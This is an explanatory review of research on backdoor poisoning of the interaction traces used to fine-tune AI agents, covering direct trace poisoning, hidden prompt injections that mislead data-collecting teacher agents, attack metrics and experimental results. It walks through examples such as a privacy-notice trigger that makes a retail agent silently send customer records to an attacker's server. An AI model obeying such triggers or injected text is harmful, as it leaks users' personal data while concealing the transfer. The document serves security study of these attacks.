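# Backdoor poisoning of the interaction data used to fine-tune AI agents

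## Training agents on recorded interactions, and what a backdoor is

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It reads a web page or the output of a tool, chooses an action such as a click or a database query, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or gives up. Developers often improve agents by fine-tuning them (training an existing model further) on records of earlier agent runs. In backdoor poisoning, an attacker arranges for a small share of these records to show an agent doing something harmful whenever a chosen piece of text, called the trigger, appears. A model trained on the records learns to do the same when it sees the trigger and otherwise behaves normally.

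Much of the evidence on this attack comes from *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which tested three ways to plant a backdoor. In direct data poisoning, the attacker puts altered records into the training dataset. In environment poisoning, the attacker alters web pages or tool outputs, which cause the agent producing the records to misbehave. The third is a poisoned base model, which already contains a backdoor when a developer downloads it to fine-tune.

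### Traces, teachers and students

The record of one agent run is a trace. Boisvert and colleagues write it as a sequence of pairs:

τ = {(o1, a1), (o2, a2), …, (oT, aT)}

Here oᵢ is the agent's observation at step i, aᵢ is the action it took in response, and T is the number of steps. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to change a delivery address. The request is o₁, the agent's query to the customer database is a₁, the database's reply is o₂, and so on up to the closing message. Every observation comes from outside the agent, whether from the user, a web page, or whoever runs the tool.

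An agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, π, which gives each possible action a probability based on the observation. When a language model chooses the actions, the policy is written πθ, where θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Small models make poor agents until they are trained for the job. *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on WebArena, a benchmark built on self-hosted websites. The model completed 1% of the tasks before training and 16.3% after training on about 4,700 traces from those sites, slightly more than GPT-4 completed without such training.

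People could supply the traces, but that is slow and expensive. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's report on a family of browser agents, adds that such records are not freely available on the internet. Developers therefore have a stronger model, called the teacher agent, do the tasks and record what it does. The model that trains on these traces is the student agent. In Fara-1.5, the teacher ran on GPT-5.4 and scored 83.4% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on popular live sites. Students with 9 and 27 billion parameters scored lower, at 63.4% and 72.3%, but they can run on more modest hardware.

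Human records may not be better training data than machine-made ones. According to the *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter agent fell from 26.3% to between 8% and 10% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, after training on 22,500 human traces. The same agent rose to 45.0% after training on data from 93,000 machine-made traces. The comparison is weak evidence about human data in general, because it comes from the makers of the machine-made set and that set is about four times as large. But it helps explain why developers have moved to automatic collection.

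### Learning to imitate the recorded actions

Supervised fine-tuning turns each trace into a series of small prediction problems. At step i the student receives the user's goal g, the history so far and the current observation, and has to produce the action that the teacher took. Often it also has to produce the teacher's written reasoning, as in the web-agent pipeline of *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026). A trace of ten steps gives ten training examples in this way, and the roughly 10,000 traces of NNetNav gave about 100,000. Leaving the reasoning aside, training lowers the loss

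L(θ) = −Σ log πθ(ai | g, o1, a1, …, oi)

where the sum runs over the steps of the trace. The loss is small when the student gives the recorded actions a high probability.

That sum includes predictions only for the agent's own turns. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, reports that trainers conventionally mask the system prompt, tool definitions, user messages and observations. The model still receives the masked text as context but isn't trained to reproduce it. The details vary. For example, Awadallah and colleagues apply the loss to the reasoning and actions of the last three turns, whose screenshots the student can still see.

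Masking suits ordinary training because an agent doesn't need to reproduce the shop pages it reads. With masking, page text enters training only as the context for an action, and a backdoor has the same form: "when the page contains this, do that." The loss also doesn't depend on whether an action was wise. If a trace shows the teacher sending a customer's address to a stranger, the loss falls as the student becomes more likely to do the same in that situation. Any protection therefore has to come from the choice of traces.

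### One collection pipeline, step by step

NNetNav is a useful example because it runs without human supervision and Boisvert and colleagues built their web experiments on its method and published data. Its pipeline acts on a website first and works out the task afterwards. This order is meant to avoid problems with the more obvious way to collect traces, which is to have a model invent tasks for a website and then have an agent attempt them. Murty and colleagues point out that a model looking at a site's front page tends to invent plausible tasks that nobody can carry out there, and misses anything deeper in the site.

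An explorer agent browses a website with no set task, acting as a persona, which is a short description of the kind of person who might use the site. After each action, another component writes a short description of what changed on the page. After 4 steps, a labelling component uses those descriptions to infer a goal that would explain the run so far. A scoring component then gives the run a 1 or a 0, depending on how well the changes match the inferred goal. If the score is 0, the pipeline abandons the run and starts another. If it is 1, the pipeline stores the goal and the trace so far as a training demonstration, and the explorer continues. The pipeline repeats this check every 4 steps up to step 40, so one long run can yield several demonstrations, with later goals building on earlier ones.

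The explorer had no set goal when it acted, so its actions may be a poor way to reach the goal that the labeller later inferred. The pipeline therefore generates a new action for each stored observation to fit that goal. It can also make fresh attempts at the goal, two in this case, and keep whichever attempt scores best. The explorer, labeller and scorer are all the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, with different prompts. The pipeline produced 10,272 demonstrations, 5,577 from 15 live websites (including Amazon, GitHub and BBC News) and the rest from 5 self-hosted ones.

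The scorer checks whether a run accomplished its supposed goal. That is a sensible criterion for training competent agents, but a run can meet it and still include harmful actions. The scorer is also given only descriptions of page changes, not the pages themselves, and no person reviews the individual steps.

### How much training now relies on recorded interactions

NNetNav covered 20 sites. Two years later, *BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran up to 300 browsers at once over addresses from Common Crawl, a regularly refreshed snapshot of the public web. It recorded 203,238 traces, each on a different website, totalling about 1.8 million steps. Address filters removed dead links, near-empty pages, benchmark sites and known sensitive hosts. After collection, the researchers discarded runs that ended improperly, and a judge model used each remaining task description and the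 last three screenshots to decide whether the agent had succeeded. About 30% of the steps remained. The operator of each website controlled what the collecting agent read there.

Microsoft's pipeline for Fara had accumulated about 1.57 million steps by May 2026, and web traces made up 60% of the final training mix. Awadallah and colleagues admitted a trace only if it passed automatic checks on correctness, efficiency, and whether the agent stopped to ask before irreversible steps. They also built six sandboxed imitations of common web applications, such as email and calendars, where they control every page, but these supplied only about an eighth of the mix. Controlled environments can also contain outside material. The desktops behind the *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* held real spreadsheets and some 10,000 presentations from a public archive, and part of the resulting data went into training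 Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a released model.

Many developers skip collection and use traces that others have published. *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) converted 13 public datasets, including both NNetNav sets, into a common format and released 1.3 million training traces. About four-fifths of them come from one synthetic tool-use set whose traces average 1.3 rounds, so they are barely interactions. The paper's automatic quality checks concern form: whether tool calls have the right format, whether most of them come with a written thought, and whether the conversation ends properly.

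Real users' sessions are becoming available too. Since April 2026, Hugging Face, a public host for models and datasets, has supported direct uploads of session logs from coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Its announcement, *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026), lists building training data as one of the purposes, and its documentation, *Agent Traces*, warns uploaders that a trace might expose secrets and personal data. Researchers have also gathered these logs in bulk. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular code repositories, collected from public pages with no opt-in, and *SWE-chat* (2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who opted in. Researchers offer these collections for studying how agents behave. Their existence does not show that anyone trains on them, but the format would not prevent a developer from doing so.

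Companies that run agents have the largest supply of interaction data. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on what users do with its output. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens of user interaction, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, tests for regressions and can release a new version about every five hours. This is reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes rather than imitating recorded actions. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub has trained on interaction data from individual Copilot plans since 24 April 2026 unless the user opts out. Business and enterprise plans are exempt. GitHub had already trained on interactions from Microsoft employees and reported that users accepted more of the model's suggestions in several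 languages. It did not say which training method it uses, so the change is better evidence of demand for interaction data than of any particular exposure to poisoned traces.

### What a backdoor is

Boisvert and colleagues define a backdoor as a policy that switches. Let t be the trigger, and let θ′ be the weights after fine-tuning. Then

πθ′(o) = π†(o) if t ∈ o, and πθ′(o) = π⋆(o) otherwise.

The normal policy, π⋆, does what the user asked. In most of the experiments, the malicious policy, π†, sends the user's details or goal to a server that the attacker controls, and the agent can then continue the task as usual. The trigger looks harmless.

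The formula describes what the attacker wants, and a trained model only approximates it. The same weights produce both the normal and the malicious behaviour, with no explicit test for t, so the trigger sometimes fails to produce the malicious action and the action sometimes appears without the trigger. "Contains t" can also cover many kinds of pattern. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have used single words, long templates, themes and even a change of language as triggers, and they suggest thinking of a trigger as a class of patterns. They distinguish backdoors from what they call safety alignment drift, where fine-tuning changes a model's safety behaviour in general, without needing a trigger.

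Two other attacks on agents can look the same from outside, but the differences are easy to see if we describe an agent's state as a pair (θ, M), as *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) does. Here θ is the weights and M is whatever the surrounding software keeps between tasks, such as memories or saved skills.

In a one-off prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent may obey them while they are in its context. This changes neither θ nor M, so the attack ends when the content is removed. Memory poisoning changes M by adding hostile text to the agent's notes or to a document store it consults. That text can mislead the agent in many later tasks, but an operator who finds it can read and delete it.

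A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, θ, so wiping the agent's memory doesn't remove it, and every copy of the weights contains it. The trigger does not have to contain an instruction, because training has already tied the action to it, so an ordinary notice about privacy or accessibility can serve as one. The attacker still has to get that text in front of the deployed agent, through a page it visits or a tool it calls. Li and colleagues also count an attack as a fine-tuning attack only if the change in behaviour comes from a change in the model's parameters. A prompt injection can also be used to create a backdoor, as in environment poisoning, where a prompt injection on the teacher puts a backdoor into the student.

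### Measuring a backdoor

Four quantities recur in experiments on these attacks. The poison rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the malicious action. The task success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly for its user. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tasks in which the agent performs the malicious action, and the false-trigger rate is the share of untriggered tasks in which it does so. As probabilities, the last two are

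attack success rate = Pr(malicious action | trigger present)

false-trigger rate = Pr(malicious action | trigger absent)

Boisvert and colleagues count a data leak as successful only if the agent uses the address the attacker chose, so that the data would reach the attacker.

In a hypothetical example, a developer fine-tunes an agent on 10,000 examples, 200 of which are poisoned, for a poison rate of 2%. The agent then attempts 100 test tasks twice, first unmodified and then with the trigger inserted. Without the trigger, it completes 42 tasks and leaks data in 1, so its task success rate is 42% and its false-trigger rate is 1%. With the trigger, it completes 40 tasks and leaks data in 96, so the attack success rate is 96%. Since only 4 tasks had no leak, the agent also leaked data in at least 36 of the 40 tasks it completed. If an agent trained on clean data completes 41 of the unmodified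 tasks, a developer who compares only task success will see no problem and may even prefer the poisoned agent.

Boisvert and colleagues call an attack stealthy when both task success and attack success are high. But an agent could leak data on every untriggered task and still complete them all, so task success would not reveal the leaks. The false-trigger rate would reveal them, and Syros and colleagues use it as their measure of stealth.

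### The two test beds

τ-Bench tests agents that serve customers with the help of tools. (The name has nothing to do with the τ that denotes a trace.) The agent receives a company policy and a set of tools, and talks to a customer whom another language model plays. In the retail part it must first establish who the customer is, and can then cancel or modify pending orders, arrange returns and exchanges, or change an address. Boisvert and colleagues used 500 retail tasks for training and 115 for testing. The airline part is much smaller, with 25 tasks for each. Personal data is everywhere in this benchmark, which makes it a natural place to study leaks. It also shows why developers fine-tune at all: Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, completed 22.6% of the retail test tasks as downloaded and 41.7% after training on clean traces.

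WebArena-Lite contains 165 tasks from WebArena, whose sites include a shop, a discussion forum, a code host, a map service and a content management system. The agent sees each page as a text outline of its elements and responds with commands such as click, type and scroll. Boisvert and colleagues added a command for calling outside services because the planned leak required it and an agent can take only the actions its software accepts. They consider such calls natural for web agents, and some existing agents do combine browsing with calls to outside services. An attack on an agent that can only click and type would need a different malicious action.

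Both test beds are small enough for chance to affect the results. A task success rate of 42% on the retail tasks, with three runs per task, has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. The standard error is about 2 points for a rate of 16% on WebArena-Lite, with two runs per task, and about 4.4 points for a rate of 18% on the 25 airline tasks, with three runs per task. These estimates are probably too small because they treat repeated runs of a task as independent. A gap of three or four points in task success between a clean and a poisoned agent could therefore easily be noise, but a jump in attack success from zero to above 90% is too large to be due to chance.

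## Poisoned traces placed directly in the training data

The simplest way to plant a backdoor in an agent is to write the malicious action into its training traces. Two 2024 studies tried this on language-model agents, and the distinctions they drew still help in interpreting newer results.

### Early experiments on agents

*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) classifies agent backdoors by where the trigger sits and by what the attack changes. The trigger can sit in the user's request or in an observation from the environment. The attack can change the final result, such as which product the agent buys, or only an intermediate step, leaving the final result correct. An attacker can corrupt more in an agent than in a chatbot that only gives an answer, because the agent also takes many steps that its user may never look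 at.

Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop that contributes about 350 traces to AgentInstruct, a training collection covering six kinds of agent task. The backdoor made the agent favour one brand of sneakers. In one version, the trigger was the user's request for sneakers, and the agent searched only for that brand. In the other, the agent searched normally, and the trigger was the brand's appearance in the search results. The agent then bought that brand even if another product suited the user better. GPT-4 wrote the poisoned traces from instructions that included the attack's aim, and the fine-tuned model was Llama-2-7B-Chat.

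With 50 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded 100% of the time when the trigger was in the request and 78% of the time when it was in the search results. With 5 traces, the rates were 37% and 17%. Some of the successes in the search-results version were coincidental, because agents trained on clean data behaved as the attacker wanted 7% to 9% of the time.

Those 50 traces made up 2.6% of the whole training set but 12.5% of the shopping examples. Yang and colleagues rightly report both figures, since a poison rate is hard to interpret without knowing which set of examples it refers to.

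The attack made the agents' purchases worse for the user. To separate the effect of the poison from the effect of extra data, Yang and colleagues also trained an agent on 50 additional clean traces for the same requests. On sneaker requests, the poisoned agents earned a lower average reward than that agent, 48.3 instead of 61.8 when the request was the trigger and 40.0 instead of 54.8 when the search results were. The poisoned agents completed at least as many purchases, but they more often bought something that didn't fit the user's request, which a dissatisfied customer might notice.

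Another of their experiments avoided this problem by attacking an intermediate step. The agent could choose from three translation tools, and the poisoned traces always used the same one. The resulting agent preferred that tool and still completed about as many tasks as a clean agent. A single call would let the tool's operator read the user's text.

Later researchers have also combined triggers in the user's request with triggers in the environment. In *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025), the attack begins with a rare phrase in the request and continues through a series of triggers taken from the environment. Each trigger steers the agent to a page or state where it will meet the next.

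The other early study, *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuned three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters on operating-system commands, web navigation and shopping. It used at most 500 poisoned examples and reported attack success of at least 85% for every combination of model, task and fine-tuning method, with no malicious actions when the trigger was absent.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, cautions that the low count of five hundred went with poisoning half of the task data. The true share may have been higher. Wang and colleagues give 50% in their description of the set-up, but their comparison of poison rates repeats the main results for one model, ChatGLM3-6B, and labels them 100%. In the same comparison, a poison rate of 20% gave attack success rates from 35% to 100% on the operating-system task,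 depending on the fine-tuning method. The test sets were also small. Every attack success rate on that task is a multiple of 5%, as one would expect from about 20 test cases.

Another reason not to read BadAgent as evidence about contaminated datasets is that it assumes an attacker who trains the model and then publishes the weights for others to use. This attacker controls the training method and can poison as much of the data as they like, whereas someone who only contributes traces to another developer's dataset has much less control.

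### What a data provider controls and needs to know

In direct data poisoning, as Boisvert and colleagues set it up, the weaker attacker poses as a data provider and the developer does the training. This attacker has access to the training data but not to the model's parameters, which Li and colleagues call the most common assumption in current research on fine-tuning attacks. Boisvert and colleagues presented their work at the ACM conference CAIS in May 2026.

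Their attack puts the trigger in an observation and the harm in an intermediate step, so the user still gets the right result. Yang and colleagues had used triggers in observations only for attacks that changed the final result. The new combination suits an attacker well because the user doesn't have to type anything unusual and doesn't receive the wrong order.

A poisoned trace has the form

τ† = {(o1, a1), …, (o†, a†), …, (oT, aT)}

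where o† is an observation containing the trigger and a† is the malicious action. All the other pairs can come from an ordinary successful run, and they teach the student to do its job much as a clean trace would. This is why an attacker can hope to add a backdoor without making the agent worse at its work, although whether that hope holds is an empirical question.

To write such a trace, the attacker must know how the developer's agent receives its observations and which actions its software will accept. A trigger in the wrong format may not resemble anything the deployed agent sees, and a call to a tool that doesn't exist will fail. Boisvert and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the developer will use supervised fine-tuning on agent traces. Anyone can look up most of this for a public benchmark or a published dataset.

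The attacker does not need to access the model or know the training settings, the rest of the developer's data, or exactly where the agent will run.

The experiments favor the attacker slightly more than this description suggests. Boisvert and colleagues made their poisoned examples by altering traces of the same kind as the clean ones, so the two matched in style, tools and tasks. A real data provider who had never seen the developer's other data might produce traces that stand out more or transfer less well. But an attacker can easily match a widely used public dataset by downloading and editing it.

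A provider also can't decide what share of the final training set their traces will make up. If a developer combines several sources, a poison rate of 50% would require the attacker to supply half of the combined data. The results at 5% are therefore more informative about this kind of attack than those at 50%.

### A poisoned retail conversation

In the retail version on τ-Bench, only a small part of a trace has to change. A customer asks a shop's agent to check that the address on their account and orders is correct. The agent asks for an email address and uses it to look up the account. The database returns the customer's record, with their name, address, payment methods and order numbers.

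In the poisoned trace, the record has one extra field, a notice about how the shop handles personal data. It reads like routine legal text and contains no instruction to the agent. The agent next calls a tool that sends the customer's record to an outside server. It then finishes what the customer wanted and signs off politely, without mentioning the transfer.

A developer who keeps only successful runs would have no reason to discard this one, because the agent completed the task. Format checks like those Song and colleagues applied to their combined dataset would not remove it either, since every tool call is well formed. Someone reading the whole conversation might well ask why a request about an address led the agent to contact an outside server. But someone who read only the notice would see nothing wrong, and the call itself could be legitimate in a shop that shares data with a delivery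 company. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the harm becomes clear only from the user's goal and the steps before the call, and the guardrail models they tried were poor at detecting such traces.

In the example in the paper's appendix, the database returns one fictional customer's record, but the agent sends out another's. This may be an editing slip. If the training traces had the same fault, however, the student could have learned to send a plausible customer record instead of the one it retrieved, and a measure of success based on the destination address would not detect the difference.

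### The experiment and its main results

For the retail experiments, Boisvert and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-72B as the teacher agent and GPT-4o as the simulated customer. The teacher went through the training tasks ten times, and the researchers kept only the successful runs. This gave 4,000 samples, a tenth of which they held back for validation. To poison a trace, they inserted the notice into the result of an ordinary tool call and put the malicious call immediately after it.

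For the web experiments, they started from the published NNetNav data for WebArena's self-hosted sites, about 45,000 pairs of observations and actions. They copied some of the observations, added a trigger (a block of text about web accessibility that a human visitor would not see), and replaced the recorded action with one that sends the user's goal to the attacker. The original observations stay in the dataset with their normal actions. The student model therefore trains on nearly identical pages with and without the trigger, which should help it associate the malicious action with the trigger rather than something else on the page. Syros and colleagues add matched clean examples to their coding data for the same purpose.

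The poison rate is the share of whole conversations poisoned in the retail data and the share of single steps poisoned in the web data. A 5% rate means about 200 poisoned conversations in the retail data, each with one malicious step among many normal ones, and about 2,250 poisoned steps in the web data.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the retail data, and the larger Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B on the web data. Counting repeats, each agent had 345 test runs on the retail tasks or 330 on WebArena-Lite. Here are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in per cent:

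| Training data | Retail: task success | Retail: attack success | Web: task success | Web: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model as downloaded) | 22.6 | – | 11.1 | – |
| Clean traces only | 41.7 | – | 17.5 | – |
| 5% poisoned | 35.4 | 99.7 | 17.1 | 99.0 |
| 25% poisoned | 36.5 | 100 | 18.0 | 100 |
| 50% poisoned | 39.1 | 100 | 16.2 | 39.8 |

At 5% poisoning, the backdoor already works almost every time, so adding more poison can hardly improve it. The retail success rate of 99.7%, with its reported error of 0.32 points, corresponds to one failure in roughly 310 runs. The test had 345 runs, so some conversations presumably ended before the agent saw the trigger.

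None of these agents performed the malicious action when the trigger was absent, which is strong evidence that the model had learned a conditional behaviour rather than a general habit of sending data away. But even if an agent makes no false leaks in 345 independent runs, its true false-trigger rate could still be as high as about 0.9% (the usual 95% upper bound is 3 divided by the number of runs). In a busy shop, even a much lower rate would produce accidental leaks, which someone monitoring outgoing traffic might spot.

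The one low attack success rate in the table, 39.8% on the web at a poison rate of 50%, results from how Boisvert and colleagues chose among the versions of the model saved during training. They picked the one with the highest task success, as they expect a developer would. Other versions from the same training run had perfect attack success but completed fewer tasks. Selecting for task success may therefore weaken a backdoor by accident, but it had no such effect at poison rates of 5% or 25%, so it isn't a reliable defense. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the same 50% share of poisoned web data, leaked the user's goal in every triggered run.

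Choosing a version by its benchmark score also tends to make the web figures for task success a little too high, because the scores are noisy and the highest of several has probably benefited from chance. This shouldn't favour poisoned agents over clean ones if the researchers chose among similar numbers of versions of each, but it is another reason to give little weight to differences of a point or two.

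### Whether the poisoned agent works as well as a clean one

Boisvert and colleagues describe the backdoor as hidden behind better performance, correctly noting that poisoned agents consistently complete more tasks than the untuned model. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of the retail tasks before fine-tuning and between 35.4% and 39.1% after training on poisoned data. A developer who bought a set of traces and saw that improvement would probably be satisfied with them.

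But fine-tuning on clean traces raised the same model to 41.7%. Compared with that, the agent trained on 5% poisoned data lost 6.4 percentage points. Each of the two scores has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the difference between them has one of

√(2.65² + 2.57²) ≈ 3.7 points.

The gap is therefore about 1.7 standard errors. If poisoning had no effect on task success, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in twelve. This is suggestive but falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gaps at 25% and 50% are smaller, at 5.2 and 2.6 points, and more easily explained by chance.

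The 3-billion-parameter model also completed fewer retail tasks when its training data was poisoned. It completed 36.8% after clean training and 33.0%, 34.5% and 29.6% at the three poison rates, compared with 9.0% as downloaded. All six poisoned retail agents therefore did worse than the clean agent of the same size. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the six comparisons involve only two clean agents. If one of those had a lucky run of tests, all three agents compared with it would look worse.

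The performance loss also does not grow steadily with the amount of poisoned data, and for the larger model it shrinks as the amount increases. On the web tasks, the poisoned agents did not clearly do worse, scoring between 16.2% and 18.0% compared with the clean agent's 17.5%.

The reported errors also cover only random variation in testing, not in training. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data, with the examples in a different order, can change its score. Several training runs at each poison rate would give a better answer. On the evidence so far, poisoning seems more likely to lower scores on the retail tasks by a few points than to leave them unchanged.

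To use such a loss as a warning, a developer would need a comparable agent trained on data they trust. A company could train one from a large stock of its own traces, but not if it buys traces because it has none. If the data came from several providers, the developer could instead retrain the agent with each provider's data left out in turn. This requires one training run per provider, and removing data can itself change the score.

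The developer would also need more tests than the researchers ran. To detect a real drop from 41.7% to 35.4% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need roughly 900 independent test runs for each agent. A drop of that size would not be specific to a backdoor, since traces with clumsy or mistaken actions can also make an agent worse. The developer would naturally conclude that one provider's data was low quality. Dropping that provider would remove the poison, but the developer might never learn that it was there.

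The picture is different for recent models that already have extensive agent training. Syros and colleagues measured two Qwen3.5 models on two coding benchmarks before and after supervised fine-tuning on poisoned traces. Here the comparison with the original model shows a loss every time:

| Model and benchmark | Original model | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% |
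| 4 billion parameters, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% |
| 9 billion parameters, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% |
| 9 billion parameters, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% |

Not all of this decline should be blamed on the poison. Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores by about five points, close to the losses of 4.8 to 6.9 points here. Much of the decline also came from agents running out of time. Without the runs that timed out, the losses shrink to between 0.8 and 4.9 points. Syros and colleagues suspect that the student models learned to reason at length from their teacher, which could also happen with clean traces from the same teacher.

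For these models, an attacker can't rely on supervised fine-tuning to make the poisoned agent look like an improvement. The developer would see that the agent performs worse than the original model and might decide not to use it. But they couldn't tell from this comparison whether the poison or the fine-tuning caused the decline, and if they knew that fine-tuning on clean traces often has the same effect, they would have little reason to suspect an attack.

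## Web pages and tools that mislead the agent collecting the data

Direct data poisoning works only if a developer accepts traces from somebody else. A developer who collects every trace in-house avoids this, but the teacher agent that collects them still reads web pages and tool outputs that other people control. In environment poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in those pages and outputs. If the teacher follows them, its trace includes the malicious action, and the developer trains the student on that trace even though no outsider has edited the dataset.

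### From a web page to the student's weights

Boisvert and colleagues write the observation that the teacher sees as

o† = (o, t, j)

where o is the ordinary content of the page or tool output, t is the trigger and j is the injected instruction. The attacker picks j so that the teacher is likely to respond to o† with the malicious action a†. The pair (o†, a†) then becomes one more step in the trace.

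In the web experiment, the researchers added a block of text to pages that the data-collecting agent would visit. The block was invisible to human visitors but appeared in the text outline that the agent read. It presented the malicious call as a required step before using the site. When the agent, which ran on Llama-3.1-70B, made the call, it sent its goal to the attacker's address.

The run then had to pass NNetNav's labelling and scoring steps. Boisvert and colleagues regard these steps as a real obstacle for the attacker, but the obstacle may be smaller than it looks, because neither step checks for harm and a call to an outside server need not change anything on the page. In the end, 1,242 of about 54,000 observation-action pairs (2.3%) were poisoned.

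In the retail version, the attacker controls one of the tools the shop's agent uses. The tool returns an instruction to pass the customer's details to what looks like a compliance log. The training set had 4,000 samples, 200 of them poisoned.

This attacker needs to control only a page, tool or service that the teacher uses, and to know which actions the agent's software accepts. Unlike a data provider, they can't decide how many malicious steps reach the training set or what the rest of each trace looks like. This may sometimes help them, because the trace would include the teacher's own justification for the malicious step, and many students learn to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning as well as its actions.

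### How many poisoned examples an attacker can expect

The expected number of poisoned runs is a product:

poisoned runs = N × m × c × s

The developer collects N runs, each of which encounters the attacker's content with probability m. When the teacher encounters the content, it complies with probability c, and a run in which it complied passes the filters with probability s.

Boisvert and colleagues do not report these factors separately. They list an "environment injection rate" of 5% for the retail data and 2.3% for the web data, but these rates equal the final shares of poisoned samples, so readers cannot tell from them how often the teacher obeyed.

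Here is an invented example that ends near the web result. A developer collects 12,000 runs, of which 35% meet the attacker's text. The teacher complies in 60% of those, and half of the runs in which it complied pass the filters:

12,000 × 0.35 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 1,260

If half of all runs pass the filters and those runs average nine steps, the training set has 6,000 × 9 = 54,000 samples. If each poisoned run has one malicious step, 2.3% of the samples are poisoned.

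If the teacher complied 1% of the time, the same campaign would produce 21 poisoned samples, too few to have had any effect in the direct-poisoning tests on web data. Putting the attacker's text on every site the teacher visited would raise the total only to 60. Collecting more data would increase the number of poisoned samples but not their share of the data.

A resistant teacher also hurts the attacker in a way that the product does not capture. Runs in which the teacher read the text and ignored it can enter the training set too. If r is the chance that such a run survives the filters, then the malicious action follows the text in a share

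q = c·s / (c·s + (1 − c)·r)

of the surviving examples. When both kinds of run survive equally often, q is simply c. The supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when the student gives the malicious action this same probability. At 1% compliance, the student in the example would meet the text in about 2,100 runs, and the malicious action would follow in 21 of them. The attacker's text would mostly teach it to carry on with its task.

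Real students only approximate this. If the teacher obeyed in 60% of the data, a student that always takes its most probable action would obey almost every time, so it can end up more obedient than its teacher. But the calculation suggests that a few successes against a teacher that usually resists would not be enough.

Some pipelines also give the teacher model another chance to ignore the injected text. For example, when NNetNav regenerates the actions to fit the inferred goal, the model would have to follow that text again for the attack to work.

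### How an attacker reaches the collecting agent

Hostile content in web-scale training data was a problem before web agents existed. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) studied image datasets that developers distribute as lists of web addresses. Some of the domains on these lists expire, and anyone who buys one controls what later downloaders receive from it. The researchers estimated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. They also showed how an attacker could target datasets built from regular snapshots of Wikipedia by editing a page shortly before the snapshot, so that volunteers have too little time to undo the change.

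Those attackers would not have needed access to anyone's training pipeline either, so Boisvert and colleagues overstate their case when they write that all earlier work assumed such access. The new element is that the developer's own agent must turn the hostile content into an action.

How useful an expired domain would be to an attacker today depends on how the collector chooses its sites. BrowserForge recorded only one trace per website, so a single domain could have contributed at most one of its roughly 200,000 traces. Poisoning even 1% of them would have required content on more than 2,000 sites. NNetNav, by contrast, collected an average of about 370 demonstrations from each of its live websites. An attacker can't buy Amazon or GitHub, but anyone can add content to them by posting a product review or a bug report.

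Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, put their test attacks in such places, including comments, reviews, configuration files, sidebars and adverts. Anthropic also lists adverts, embedded documents and scripts that load with the page. Adverts and scripts could be especially useful to an attacker because the same one can appear on many unrelated sites, which raises m without the attacker controlling any of those sites.

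The attacker must also reach the student after deployment. The same page or tool can reach both the agent collecting the data and the student, but only if users have a reason to send the student there. Boisvert and colleagues' experiments don't show how hard it would be to reach either one, because the researchers placed the text in the test environments themselves.

### What the students learned

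The students learned to obey the injected text almost every time:

| | Retail (τ-Bench) | Web (WebArena-Lite) |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Poison rate | 5% | 2.3% |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
| Task success before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

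The results show no sign that the poison made the students worse at their work. The retail student completed slightly more tasks than the agent trained on clean traces in the direct-poisoning experiment, which completed 41.7%, but the difference is well within chance. The web student's 16.3% success rate matches what Murty and colleagues reported for the same model trained on clean traces, although they tested it on the full WebArena benchmark.

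### Whether this is more than prompt injection

Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made the students much more likely to follow the injected text. The same text worked 17% and 41% of the time on the original models, and 100% and 91.65% of the time on the students. Boisvert and colleagues use this comparison to answer an objection they raise themselves, that the student is simply falling for a prompt injection, as many agents do without any poisoning.

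That is good evidence that training made a difference. It doesn't show that the students acquired the kind of backdoor the formal model describes, in which a harmless-looking trigger t works without the instruction j. The researchers tested the students with the same injected text that had misled the teacher, including the instruction. That text was itself the trigger, so the tests show only that the students became more susceptible to it. This is less useful to an attacker, who must again display an explicit instruction that a guardrail model might flag.

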